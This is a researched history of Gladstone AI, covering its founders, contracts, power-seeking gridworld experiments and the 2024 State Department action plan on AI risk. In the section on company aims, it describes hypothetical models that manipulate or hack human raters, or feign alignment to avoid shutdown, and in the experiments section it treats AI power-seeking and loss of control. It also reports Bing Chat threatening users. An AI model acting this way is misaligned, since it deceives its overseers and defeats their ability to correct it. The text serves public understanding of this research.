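# The founding and history of Gladstone AI

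## From a mentorship startup to AI risk, 2016 to 2021

Gladstone AI is a private company that advises the US government on the national security risks of advanced AI. It became widely known in March 2024, when it published a report commissioned by the State Department that warned AI could at worst pose an "extinction-level threat to the human species". TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*, the article that broke the news, put the company's staff at four. Its founders are the brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris and Mark Beall, a former Defense Department official. The brothers came to AI risk from physics and a recruiting startup.

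### Two physicists and a restaurant app

Jeremie Harris studied physics at the University of Ottawa, earned a master's degree in biological physics at the University of Toronto in 2013, and returned to Ottawa for a doctorate on the foundations of quantum mechanics, which he did not finish. According to his author biography at Hachette Australia, he completed "most of a PhD" and held a Vanier Scholarship, a leading Canadian award for graduate research. According to *Jeremie Harris*, a profile in the course directory Coursalytics, he left to found a startup. Edouard completed a PhD in biological physics.

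The brothers began with Yazabi, a restaurant recommendation engine, before SharpestMinds, the company they became known for. Jeremie described this period to Jon Krohn in SuperDataScience's *SDS 565* (2022), a two-hour podcast interview and the fullest early account of the brothers' path. He said it took them far too long to find out that nobody wanted Yazabi. More failed ideas followed. Meanwhile, their friends from graduate school were looking for jobs and finding that a physics degree was not enough to get one.

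The University of Toronto's *Startup Job Board* gives 2016 as the founding year of SharpestMinds, and the brothers wrote in their launch announcement that Jeremie dropped out of graduate school to work on it. But Hachette Australia's wording, that a 2016 startup "eventually became SharpestMinds", fits the interview better.

The company went through the Creative Destruction Lab, a Canadian startup program, in 2016 and 2017, then joined the Winter 2018 batch of Y Combinator, the Silicon Valley incubator. According to Jeremie, Canadian investors asked first about monthly revenue and disliked that the founders were brothers, while Y Combinator asked about their worst fight and liked sibling founders. Sam Altman, now chief executive of OpenAI, ran Y Combinator at the time. TIME reported that the brothers cite this background as evidence that they have the AI industry's interests at heart, but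 it did not describe any personal dealings between them and Altman.

The startup appears to have had two founders. "Ed and Jeremie" signed the launch announcement as the founders, and the podcast Forward Thinking Founders introduced Edouard as co-founder and chief executive. Russell Pollari, who had a master's degree in biophysics from Toronto, also took part in the Winter 2018 batch, but The Org's profile, *Russell Pollari*, lists him as a founding engineer.

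### How SharpestMinds made money

In April 2018, SharpestMinds was a community with a job board. In the company's *Launch HN* (2018), a post on the Hacker News forum, the brothers offered machine-learning developers free membership if they passed an online quiz and then a technical interview. Members got exclusive job listings, practice interviews with mentors, and question sessions with hiring managers. They did not need a degree, and a few early users had dropped out of high school. The company earned money when employers hired members.

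Later the brothers moved to income-share agreements, under which a student pays nothing at first and then pays a share of salary for a fixed time. Pathrise, a competitor, described the terms in a review of the program. An aspiring data scientist asked to speak with a mentor, who interviewed them and, if satisfied, offered a stated amount of time in return for a share of their salary, typically 5% to 10%. SharpestMinds added 3% for itself. The two then worked together part-time for about 8 to 12 weeks on a machine-learning project and the job search. Students who landed a technical job within 24 months of starting paid for 12 months, and those who didn't owed nothing.

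Suppose a mentor asks for 7% and the student finds a job paying $90,000 a year. The student pays 10% of that salary in all, or $750 a month, of which $525 goes to the mentor and $225 to SharpestMinds. Over the year, the student pays $9,000 and the mentor earns $6,300. At the ends of the usual range, the same student would pay $7,200 or $11,700.

Jeremie told SuperDataScience that the design gave mentors a stronger incentive than bootcamps have to get each student hired. A bootcamp that takes a share of many students' future pay can make up for one student's failure with income from the others, but a mentor gets paid only if one particular person gets hired. The promise of later income also attracted working engineers from companies such as Facebook and Netflix, whom a job seeker could never have paid up front. He conceded that the design shares a weakness with the rest of the industry: when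 a student finds no job, it is hard to tell whether the student or the program failed, and sellers of expensive, useless courses profit from this uncertainty.

Outsiders can say little about how well the mentorship startup worked. The biography on Hachette Australia's site lists over 500 alumni and $15 million in "new salaries created". That is at most $30,000 per person, far less than a data scientist earns, so the total can't be the full pay of all the alumni. It may count raises instead.

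The company later changed hands. Altss' *SharpestMinds*, a page in an investor directory, lists it as acquired, and Jeremie mentioned a "now-acquired AI company" in GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction*, an interview that followed the March 2024 report. Neither names a buyer or a date. Jeremie had left by April 2022, but the sale may have happened at a different time. The company's site, SharpestMinds' *Find a mentor*, bore a 2024 copyright notice and still offered one-to-one mentoring. Its frequently asked questions included one about what had happened to the income-share option, which the company had presumably dropped.

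Jeremie also started a podcast through SharpestMinds. It began as *Mind the Machines*, with five episodes of career advice for people moving into data science. The founder of Towards Data Science, a popular publication on the blogging site Medium, then suggested working together, and the show took the publication's name. Its guests included Ben Goertzel, who helped define artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most tasks at or above human level. Jeremie also deliberately invited skeptics of AI risk, including the researchers Melanie Mitchell and Oren Etzioni, but they did not convince him.

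### What GPT-3 changed

Jeremie said the brothers had worried about AI since about 2015, when they read a two-part essay by Tim Urban on the blog *Wait But Why* and concluded that the technology might endanger civilization. He told SuperDataScience that AI safety was their real goal and that SharpestMinds was partly a way to learn the technology and how to build a company. SharpestMinds' launch post doesn't mention this. It says the founders started the company because they had trouble finding machine-learning jobs themselves, and that they hoped to build similar communities in other fields. The two accounts are compatible, but Jeremie's dates from 2022, after the brothers had changed course.

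The release of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 in 2020 prompted their move to AI risk. Most earlier AI systems did one job, so a program that tagged faces could not also translate. OpenAI trained GPT-3 only to predict the next word in a text, yet it could translate, answer questions, write coherent essays, produce working code and do simple arithmetic. Predicting the next word takes more than grammar. To complete "Jack and Jill went up the", for example, a model must have learned something about hills or the rhyme.

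OpenAI achieved this mainly by scaling, which means training larger AI models with more computing power and data to make them more capable. Jeremie compared this to learning calculus, which takes a textbook (the data), hours of effort (the computing power) and a big enough brain (the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it). A bird would fail no matter how long it studied the textbook. He said that researchers had spent years training the equivalent of bird brains, and that few people believed size alone would produce general ability.

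GPT-3 made that belief respectable, and the brothers extrapolated from it. Research on scaling laws had found that a language model's prediction error follows a power law, so each tenfold increase in scale cuts the error by roughly the same proportion, and the trend showed no sign of ending. Jeremie estimated that developers were building systems ten times bigger every year. If scale kept producing ability and investors kept paying for it, capabilities would rise fast with few new scientific ideas. He thought AGI might need some additions, such as reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and he considered 2030 or 2035 a mainstream estimate for its arrival.

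Jeremie's argument depended heavily on how fast AI models were growing. He first put GPT-3 at 2% of the size of a human brain, comparing parameters with synapses. Krohn corrected him to 0.02%, and Jeremie settled on 0.2%, adding that if models grew tenfold each year, such an error would delay the cause for alarm by only twelve months. That answer holds only while the tenfold growth lasts. Krohn also objected that biological neurons and their supporting tissue do things that artificial networks leave out, so engineers might have to start again from a different design. Jeremie replied that he put little weight on the brain as a model. He expected AI to reach general ability by a route so unlike evolution or childhood that nobody would recognize the last steps before it. Scaling laws do not settle the matter, because they forecast a model's average error and not which new abilities will appear.

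In 2024 Jeremie told GZERO Media that the brothers' early conviction came partly from "conversations with friends at the frontier labs, including OpenAI itself". Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. He named no friends and gave no dates, and nobody else in the interview confirmed his account. Edouard's instructor page at the Thunderbird School of Global Management, *Edouard Harris*, lists ongoing collaborations with technical teams at all three labs, which makes the friendships plausible, although instructors usually supply such biographies themselves. Jeremie added that by then a "ChatGPT moment" was clearly coming. He said this with hindsight, but he had made much the same argument based on GPT-3 in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT came out.

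### AI Tracker

By late 2021 the brothers were working on AI risk under the name Mercurius. On November 23 they announced AI Tracker, a public website that cataloged large new models and the dangers they might pose. The announcement is listed under both their names on GreaterWrong (2021), an alternative front end for the rationalist forum LessWrong.

The site mostly just displayed a spreadsheet. For each model, the brothers recorded the kinds of input and output, the parameter count and total computing used where the developer had disclosed them, the training data, the industry context and the known capabilities. They also guessed what roughly the same design could do at two to ten times the scale. They started with GPT-3 because Edouard thought that few earlier models posed a meaningful danger on their own. They made exceptions for a few smaller models. For example, they included GPT-J because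 its developers had published its weights, the numbers learned in training, which allow anyone who has them to run and alter the model.

The brothers deliberately left out extinction. In the announcement, they said they might take it up later but would focus for now on present and near-term misuse and accidents. A few months later, Jeremie told SuperDataScience that a government minister would not act on a story about a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans at nearly all tasks, that wrecks the world to make paperclips. So he started with malicious use, moved on to accidents, and only then brought up alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue what its makers intend, which he treated as accident risk on a larger scale. There was also a business reason, since companies and governments would pay for help with current risks and the income could fund alignment research.

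The brothers also worried about making matters worse. When a commenter asked for estimates of the return on investment in large models, Edouard declined, partly because the figures would be guesswork and partly because they might encourage more investment in scaling. Jeremie was similarly wary of drawing officials' attention to rival countries' AI programs because, he said, the usual reaction was to spend more and race harder while alignment remained unsolved.

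Commenters on the announcement pointed out a deeper problem, that companies could withhold information about their best models. One noted that DeepMind had trained Gopher, a model larger than GPT-3, within about six months of GPT-3's publication, but outsiders learned of it only much later. Another complained that Google would not let its researchers name LaMDA in their papers, and that a Korean company had described its largest model in a paper without naming it. This commenter wrote that outsiders knew less about the best models than they had a year before. Edouard agreed that this was a fundamental limitation of tracking from public sources, since the published numbers were only lower bounds, and possibly very weak ones. A government relying on AI Tracker could therefore underestimate how far the technology had advanced.

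### The first briefings

The brothers were also developing a version of AI Tracker for governments, alongside the public one. Jeremie said he spent his working days sending cold emails to politicians, civil servants and people in national security, asking them to talk to him.

According to TIME, the brothers began briefing the US government in 2021. By April 2022, Jeremie's podcast biography listed senior members of the Canadian cabinet, the UK Cabinet Office, and the US Departments of State, Homeland Security and Defense among those he had briefed. His Penguin Random House author page, *Jeremie Harris*, has a similar list. These lists show that he had access, at least by his own report, but not how long the meetings lasted or whether anyone changed a policy because of them.

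The brothers told TIME that many of the officials who attended the early sessions agreed that the risks were significant but said another team or department was responsible for them. The brothers said they didn't find an office with that responsibility until late 2021, when they found a State Department bureau that already dealt with chemical, biological and nuclear dangers.

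## Setting up the company and its early work, 2022 and 2023

Gladstone says it was officially set up in 2022, which matches its main corporate registration. The *Gladstone.Ai* page on HigherGov, a commercial database of federal contractors, gives August 23, 2022 as the founding date of Gladstone.AI, Inc., a for-profit Delaware corporation headquartered in Alexandria, Virginia.

HigherGov's *Gladstone Ai Usa* lists an older company, Gladstone AI USA, Inc., a Virginia corporation in the same city that was founded on October 7, 2021 and registered for federal work eight days later. It appears to be a subsidiary of the Delaware company, since another contractor directory, Sweetspot, puts the two in one corporate hierarchy in *GLADSTONE AI USA, INC*. The older company may explain why GZERO Media wrote that Gladstone had existed since the year before the State Department commissioned it in November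 2022.

The brothers called their business Mercurius until at least April 2022. Edouard gave a mercurius.ai email address when he announced AI Tracker in November 2021. An undated podcast page, *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Safety with Jeremie Harris*, lists Jeremie's website at the same domain and gives 2020 as the year he left SharpestMinds. By October 2022 Edouard was publishing research as a co-founder of Gladstone. The brothers therefore began using the new name publicly between April and October, perhaps when the company was incorporated in Delaware in August.

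Jeremie treated Mercurius and Gladstone as one business. When Jon Krohn suggested in SuperDataScience's *SDS 668* (2023) that he was now doing something completely different from Mercurius, Jeremie replied that it was "the exact same thing with a different company name", except that they now worked in the United States as well. In practice, then, Mercurius was Gladstone's earlier name, but it is unclear whether the two were legally the same company. Jeremie said the business started in Canada, while both Gladstone corporations are American. HigherGov shows only the Virginia company's present name, so that company could have started as an American branch of Mercurius and changed its name later.

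### Mark Beall joins

In the same interview, Jeremie said that he and his brother had teamed up with an old family friend who was "like a brother to us". The friend held a senior AI strategy and policy post at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which worked on bringing AI into the US military, and had separately developed the same worries. Jeremie did not name him, but the description fits Mark Beall.

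Beall was the first director of the center's strategy and policy directorate. According to ACT-IAC's *Mark Beall*, a biography from his time there, he was responsible for technical policy, communications, dealings with other agencies and foreign governments, and AI talent across the department. He previously worked on great power competition and emerging technology as a special assistant to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer. His earlier policy jobs in the Office of the Secretary of Defense covered the Middle East and South Asia, homeland defense and counterterrorism.

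He also had experience selling to the government. Thunderbird School of Global Management's *Mark Beall* describes him as a "defense technology and public sector sales leader" with more than 17 years in government and industry, including time at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business. It credits him with leading the design and implementation of the Defense Department's AI education strategy. That experience was useful to a company that would sell AI courses to the military. The brothers knew the technology and some of the people building it, but until then they had mostly reached officials by cold email.

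The brothers had already divided the work by 2022, when Jeremie told SuperDataScience that Edouard did the technical work while he himself dealt with officials and did not build the product. Beall was the first chief executive, or at least an early one. His undated Thunderbird biography calls him chief executive, and Jeremie held the title by March 2024, according to GZERO Media. Beall later became president of government affairs at the AI Policy Network, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Mark Beall, Jr*.

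### What the company set out to do

In the federal contractor listings, Gladstone says it "helps governments craft effective policy responses" to advanced AI. The SI Lab's *Gladstone AI*, a vendor directory entry, describes the mission more fully as promoting "the responsible development and adoption of AI" through safeguards against national security threats. The two threats it names are weaponization, the risk that people use AI to design or carry out catastrophic attacks, and loss of control, the risk that an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and nobody can stop or correct it.

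In an April 2023 interview with SuperDataScience, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, Jeremie said he and his brother had at first worried most about misuse, such as automated election interference and spear-phishing, in which an attacker writes a scam message for one particular victim. Because of GPT-4, he added another concern, malware that rewrites its own code to escape detection. But as models grew more capable, he had come to think that accidents might be the greater danger.

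Jeremie's reasoning started from how OpenAI trains its chat models. After the next-word training, people rate the model's answers and OpenAI adjusts it toward the ones they prefer. He argued that a capable enough model could work out that the ratings come from people at keyboards, and might then get better ratings by manipulating those people or hacking their computers than by answering well. He also described a model that understands its situation and behaves as its developers want only because they would otherwise switch it off. Researchers call this deceptive alignment. He considered it the harder problem because good behavior in testing would no longer show that the model was safe.

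He gave the labs some credit. OpenAI had let outside researchers test whether GPT-4 could copy itself or deceive people into doing tasks for it, and Anthropic had found a way for one AI model to critique and correct another against a written set of principles. But he thought competition left less and less time for such work. OpenAI had spent about six months making GPT-4 safer, which a company cannot do if its rivals are one month behind. He said part of Gladstone's work was to get the labs to stop treating the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each races because it expects the others to.

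### Courses and a procurement tool

Training was an early part of the business. Jeremie's biography for that interview mentions specialized AI courses for senior generals and for executives in several national security agencies, but gives no dates, prices or numbers of students. The founders also taught at Arizona State University's Thunderbird School of Global Management, which lists both Beall and Edouard as instructors. Gladstone's federal registration lists computer training as its main line of business, ahead of the research and policy advice for which it later became known.

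The company also built AI Observatory, a web application for government acquisition teams, which buy goods and services from contractors. According to The SI Lab, it uses GPT-4 to search and summarize procurement contracts. This version must date from March 2023 or later, because GPT-4 came out that month. The directory lists no agency that bought or used it. The product has little to do with catastrophic risk, but it fits the other half of the company's mission, helping the government adopt AI.

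### Who pays for Gladstone

Gladstone says it has no outside investors and presents this as a reason to trust its independence. Its known income comes from the government.

The clearest figures concern Gladstone.AI, Inc. and come from the Air Force. Sweetspot's *GLADSTONE.AI, INC* lists three awards, all from the Air Force, but gives their total as $1,286,000 in one place and $1,436,000 in another. The difference equals the value of a $150,000 order that the Air Force placed in January 2026, so the lower total is probably out of date.

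That order belongs to a contract for modernizing flight tests with AI. According to Federal Compass' *Air Force Award*, the 412th Test Wing signed the contract on June 20, 2025 and placed a first order for $570,000 the same day. The second order brought the contract's total to $720,000. HigherGov's *FA930125D0005* (2025) lists a ceiling of $4,999,999 over three years and Gladstone as the only bidder in an open competition. Under this type of contract, the Air Force orders work as needed and may never spend the full amount.

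If the three awards Sweetspot lists include both flight-test orders, the remaining one was worth $716,000. It may well have paid for courses, since Federal Compass classifies Gladstone's Air Force work as mainly education and training.

These totals exclude the $250,000 State Department contract behind the 2024 action plan. HigherGov lists a January 11, 2023 award to the Virginia company without an amount, while Sweetspot lists no awards to that company. Gladstone's federal business up to early 2026 was therefore worth at least about $1.4 million.

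Having no investors removes one conflict of interest, because nobody with shares in an AI lab, or with a fund to repay, can press the founders to soften a warning or grow faster. But Gladstone sells advice and training on AI to the government, so it has a financial reason to want officials to take the subject seriously, and a single $570,000 order is a lot of money for a staff of four. This makes it more independent of the AI industry than of its customers. The contracts can't be the origin of the founders' views, though, because Jeremie and Edouard were publishing warnings about large models in 2021, before any of the awards with known dates.

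### Experiments on power-seeking

In October 2022 Edouard published a series of Gladstone experiments on instrumental convergence, the idea that intelligent systems with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. Jeremie gave SuperDataScience the informal argument that, whatever an AI is trying to do, switching it off or taking away its resources never makes it more likely to succeed. An AI might therefore seek power even though nobody gave it that goal.

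To test this, Edouard needed a way to measure power. He used a definition by the AI researcher Alex Turner, who writes the word in capitals to separate it from the everyday meaning. Imagine an agent that does not yet know its goal. A position has high POWER if the agent could do well from there whatever the goal turns out to be. More exactly, POWER is the average value that an optimal agent can get from a state, taken over many possible goals:

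POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's starting state, and a goal is a list of rewards, one for each state. R(s) is the reward for the starting state, and V(s) is the most total reward the agent can collect from there by acting perfectly. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the starting state itself. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. A reward one step away is multiplied by γ, a reward two steps away by γ², and so on. The fraction in front turns the total into something like an average reward per step, so that it does not grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

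Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. An agent at a dead end can only stay there and collect the same reward forever. That reward averages 1/2, so the dead end has a POWER of 1/2. An agent at a junction with three end states must choose one and remain there. It will choose the best, and the highest of three such random numbers averages 3/4, so the junction has a POWER of 3/4. The agent does better at the junction only because it can choose.

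In this example γ cancels out because the choice is only one step away. It does matter in a corridor that leads to the junction, where POWER is 1/2 + γ/4. For a short-sighted agent with γ at 0.01, the corridor's POWER is about 0.50, about the same as the dead end's. For a far-sighted agent with γ at 0.99, it is about 0.75, almost as high as the junction's.

Edouard found the same pattern in gridworlds, simple computer environments in which an agent moves from cell to cell. In a maze, a short-sighted agent had the most POWER at junctions, less in corridors and least at dead ends, and all junctions gave it about the same POWER. A far-sighted agent had the most POWER in a few cells near the center of the maze, from which it could reach everything else quickly. The pattern held on a larger, irregular grid of 220 cells. This suggested that several far-sighted agents could come into conflict, since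 they would all want the same few cells, but experiments with one agent could not show that.

He then put two agents on the grid, one representing a human and the other an AI, and made the AI dominant. Even when their final goals did not conflict, the two on average competed over which states were useful to hold. Edouard considered this direct experimental evidence for instrumental convergence, but only in the settings he had studied.

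Those settings were very simple. The worlds were small grids, and the agents played perfectly, which no trained AI system does. In the single-agent experiments he drew each cell's reward independently at random, whereas developers train a real system toward particular goals. One reader also questioned whether having options is the same as having power. A newborn has more possible futures than an adult but hardly more power, and a car buyer who publicly commits to paying no more than $5,000 gives up options but may get a better deal by doing so.

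Edouard answered that such questions were easy to test, and Gladstone released its code, POWERplay, so that others could try. The package let users reproduce every figure in the series and design their own worlds. He hoped a curious graduate student who knew some Python could repeat the experiments within an hour and have new results within a week.

The experiments' implications for real AI are more doubtful. In April 2023 Jeremie applied the idea of power-seeking to Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4 and had threatened users who wrote about its weaknesses. He said this was starting to fit some of the more extreme arguments about risk, but added that outsiders lacked the data to know. The philosopher David Thorstad objected in 2026 to inferring danger from arguments of this kind. POWER measures how useful a position would be to a perfect planner with a random goal. An AI could benefit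 from more resources, as nearly any person or company could, and still not try to take them by force. Whether it would try depends on the goals and limits it picked up in training, which the gridworlds leave out.

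## The State Department contract and the 2024 action plan

The office the brothers found in late 2021 was the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, which Jeremie and Beall briefed. TIME reported that the bureau invited bids in October 2022 for a study to help it decide whether to add AI to the list of risks it monitors.

Gladstone won the $250,000 contract. TIME dates the commission to November 2022, but the company's announcement, reproduced in beSpacific's *An Action Plan to increase the safety and security of advanced AI*, says October. The main work may have begun later. Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) wrote in *Defense in Depth* that they developed the plan over thirteen months. Thirteen months before its delivery was January 2023, when Gladstone's Virginia company received a federal award of unlisted size that may have been this contract.

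The company first produced a survey of AI technologies and research trends in 2023. It delivered the 247-page action plan on February 26, 2024, and published it on March 11. The first page states that the views in the plan are not those of the State Department or the US government. *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene* (Egan, 2024) reports that a department official repeated this when confirming the commission to CNN. The White House responded by praising President Biden's existing executive order on AI and urging Congress to pass bipartisan legislation, but did not endorse the plan. The State Department did not answer TIME's question about what the bureau had decided, so it is unclear whether the study served its original purpose.

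### Two hundred conversations

The action plan drew on conversations with more than 200 people in the US, British and Canadian governments, cloud computing companies, AI safety organizations and the frontier labs. Jeremie told GZERO Media that Gladstone sought out every informed camp, including skeptics of AI risk. At the labs, Gladstone spoke to executives and to the policy, safety and capabilities teams. It also held workshops where officials and weapons experts from across the US government looked for weaknesses in the analysis and recommendations.

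The plan quotes unnamed lab employees, one of whom said it would be "horribly bad" if a certain next-generation model were ever released openly, because its powers of persuasion could "break democracy" if someone used them to manipulate voters. Gladstone also asked experts at the labs to estimate the chance that an AI incident would have "global and irreversible effects" during 2024. Their answers ranged from 4% to 20%. Egan reported that Gladstone called these estimates informal and probably biased. Even the highest estimate implied an 80% chance of no such incident, so an uneventful 2024 does not show that the experts were wrong.

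### Why the authors wanted the government to step in

The plan deals with two kinds of catastrophe. One is weaponization, which includes the use of AI systems to find unknown software flaws, run disinformation campaigns, design biological weapons or control swarms of drones. The plan describes a hypothetical user who types a one-line command to crash the North American power grid and gets a response that works. VentureBeat noted in its summary of the plan that no AI system could yet carry out such attacks in full, but that there were early signs of progress.

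The action plan's argument that humans could lose control of AI rests on an idea Edouard had tested in his gridworlds, that capable AI systems would tend to seek power almost regardless of their goals. The plan cites Alex Turner's work on power-seeking, but describes the size of this risk as uncertain and says that its argument had to rely on theory.

The action plan argued that competition between labs made both risks worse. If the first company to build AGI takes most of the profits, every lab has a strong reason to move fast and little commercial reason to spend on safety or security. Some labs spend on them anyway out of real concern, but the plan concluded that self-regulation would not end the prisoner's dilemma that Jeremie had described in 2023. It also warned that thieves could steal the most advanced models from poorly secured labs.

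OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Nvidia had said publicly that AGI could arrive by 2028. Gladstone wanted rules in place before then, but conceded that regulation could do harm if the technology developed more slowly than expected.

### From interim safeguards to a treaty

The action plan ordered its proposals so that quick measures would buy time for slow ones. Over the first one to three years, the executive branch would set up an AI Observatory to monitor the field. (Gladstone's procurement tool had the same name but a different purpose.) The government would also impose interim safeguards on developers, create a task force to oversee them, and tighten controls on the supply chain for advanced AI, including chip exports. The plan named four existing laws that might allow this without Congress, among them the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry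 for national defense. It cautioned that these laws might not apply, in which case it recommended that the government ask the labs to comply voluntarily.

Meanwhile, agencies would train officials, agree on warning signs of an AI emergency and write contingency plans. The government would also develop technical standards and pay for research on safety and alignment. Gladstone had a commercial interest in the training proposal, since it sold AI courses to the government.

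From about the fourth year, a new regulator, the Frontier AI Systems Administration, would license the development and deployment of advanced models. Congress would make developers liable for harm their systems caused and create criminal penalties for serious violations. Publishing the weights of a powerful model might be punishable by prison. In an emergency, officials could suspend a license or halt work, and a company could sue for its losses if the intervention later proved unjustified.

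The last step was to extend these rules abroad through a treaty, an International AI Agency to check compliance, and supply chain controls coordinated with allies. The plan relied mainly on chips because training a frontier model takes large numbers of them and few countries can make them. Gladstone suggested granting export licenses only for chips with built-in technology that could reveal their use in a large training run. It acknowledged that overly strict controls could help foreign chipmakers and weaken American influence.

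### How the compute thresholds would work

The new regulator would sort AI models mainly by the amount of computation used to train them, counted in basic arithmetic operations. Computation is only a rough guide to what a model can do, but a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test.

The plan includes a four-tier example. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz gives the fullest outside account of it in *On the Gladstone Report* (2024).

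| Tier | Operations used in training | Treatment in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 10²³ | Developers could publish the weights |
| 2 | 10²³ to 10²⁴ | Developers must check the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge; 70% moves it to Tier 3 |
| 3 | 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ | Developers must protect the weights and presumably could not publish them |
| 4 | Above 10²⁵ | Too dangerous to develop for now |

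Each tier starts at ten times the computation of the previous tier. A developer could choose to put a smaller model in Tier 3, accepting its stricter rules in return for protection from strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm even if it was not careless.

OpenAI had not disclosed how much computation it used for GPT-4, but Mowshowitz cited an outside estimate of 2.1×10²⁵ operations, which would put the model in Tier 4, along with Google's Gemini Ultra. By that reading, the example would forbid companies to train models like those they were already selling. TIME described the suggested limit differently, as just above the computation used for GPT-4 and Gemini. The regulator could raise the limit as evidence of safety accumulated, or lower it if existing models turned out to have dangerous abilities.

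Gladstone chose the thresholds using what it called an AI breakout timeline, the time someone would need to train a system from scratch that matched the best available. Its example aims for a timeline of 18 months for a model equivalent to GPT-4, under worst-case assumptions. If such a model takes 2.1×10²⁵ operations and a rogue developer can perform 10²⁴ a month, training takes 21 months, which leaves the government time to notice and respond. If better algorithms then halve the computation needed, training takes ten and a half months, which is less than the 18-month target.

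The authors knew that better algorithms could eventually make any control based on computation ineffective. They suggested that the regulator might block the publication of research that makes training more efficient, but conceded that this could hurt American companies and be unworkable. A commenter on Mowshowitz's review added that the limits themselves would speed up such research by giving every developer a reason to use less computation.

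### Objections and replies

Greg Allen, who ran an AI center at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told TIME that the government was "extremely unlikely" to outlaw training above a threshold. Its policy was to attach reporting and other requirements to large training runs, and he expected this to continue "absent some kind of exogenous shock". Mowshowitz largely accepted this forecast but expected more shocks. He replied that a year or two earlier Allen would probably have said the same about reporting requirements, and then a shock had come.

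The brothers knew many in the industry would find the plan overzealous. Jeremie told VentureBeat that the debate had polarized since ChatGPT, with big technology companies lobbying for light regulation and others demanding an unrealistic complete stop. But he believed many executives and researchers at the labs wanted more caution than competition allowed, which gave the government an opportunity to act.

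Allen's other objection concerned open-source AI. He sympathized with the worry about openly published models, but he asked whether a US ban would just move the open-source community to Europe. Edouard said the authors had spent a long time looking for alternatives to a ban. Users can cheaply remove the safeguards from a model once they have its weights, and nobody can recall a published model. "All you can do is just take the damage," he told TIME. This explains why he wanted a ban, but not how the plan would keep the community from moving abroad. The plan could address that only through its international rules, which come last in the sequence. William Falcon, chief executive of the AI company Lightning AI, wrote that closed models were more likely than open ones to cause a catastrophe.

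Other critics attacked the interviews. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, declined to comment to VentureBeat but pointed to a social media post that he said summed up his view, apparently a complaint that the survey was unscientific. A commenter on the post wrote that a Twitter poll would give more representative data. Jeremie's account of the interviews to GZERO Media wasn't addressed to these critics, but it comes closest to a reply. It shows that the authors looked for a range of views, but not how common each view was. Mowshowitz, who believed that many lab employees did have such fears, pointed out that the plan's main passage on the labs' lack of safeguards quoted only three people out of about 200. A skeptic could assume that these were the three most worried. Mowshowitz wanted to know what percentage thought their lab was unprepared.

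His review was still broadly favorable. He praised the authors for making concrete, detailed proposals and judged the interventions "directionally wise". He preferred the whole plan to doing nothing, if other countries would cooperate. But he already shared the authors' concerns, and he doubted that the plan would persuade an informed skeptic. He also thought it left out the best arguments against regulation: that governments usually regulate badly and that large companies learn to turn the rules to their advantage. He saw no explanation of why China would sign the treaty or what would happen if it didn't.

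Mowshowitz's main complaint was that the thresholds were far too low and would drive AI development overseas. He would not have banned training below 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the example's limit, and he thought 10²⁸ more likely in practice. Edouard replied in the comments that the figures were only examples, meant to show how a regulator could calculate consistent thresholds. He wrote that the field was changing too fast for fixed numbers to stay useful while officials spent months digesting the plan. The executive summary does leave regulators to set their own thresholds. Mowshowitz accepted the correction but predicted that readers would treat the numbers as proposals anyway. The dispute was not only about the example, because a regulator who wanted 18 months' warning of a GPT-4 equivalent, under worst-case assumptions, would presumably end up with strict limits too.

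### Beall's super PAC

Beall was still Gladstone's chief executive in January 2024, when he spoke to VentureBeat about AI policy in Washington. By the time the plan came out in March, he had left to start Americans for AI Safety, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates). His co-founder, Brendan Steinhauser, was a Republican consultant, but Beall described the group as bipartisan. They wanted AI safety to be a key issue in the 2024 elections and Congress to pass a law on it by the end of the year. Beall said they had secured initial funding and planned to raise millions of dollars, but the group did not tell TIME what its funding commitments were. Congress passed no such law that year, and it is unclear what became of the group.

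The super PAC launched on March 11, the day Gladstone published the plan. VentureBeat found it strange for a political group to launch alongside a supposedly non-political report by one of its founders. Jeremie answered that the State Department had asked Gladstone to be a "neutral source of expert technical analysis", that the company had taken no outside funding, and that Beall ran the super PAC independently. He said Gladstone had no part in the timing.

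His answer covers who controlled the super PAC, but not whether Beall was already planning to campaign for AI legislation while he was helping to write recommendations for it. Beall himself connected the two, praising Gladstone's "academic paper" and adding that "now, the real work begins". Jeremie told VentureBeat that Gladstone would next step up its own briefings to encourage Congress and the executive branch to act in line with the plan.

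Beall later joined the AI Policy Network, where he directs relations with Congress and the executive branch, according to the Federation of American Scientists. He testified at a House hearing on June 25, 2025, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025). Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes Representative Jill Tokuda telling him that his testimony made clear that superintelligence was among the largest existential threats. But he also warned against too much regulation, blaming "regulatory overcorrection" for much of the country's lack of nuclear energy and arguing for "smart guardrails" at the federal level in Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race*.

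### What became of the proposals

At first, federal policy moved further from the plan. In January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order, including the reporting requirements that Allen had contrasted with a ban. Trump also rescinded a Biden framework for controlling worldwide access to AI chips. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, described the new approach as promoting American AI technology abroad.

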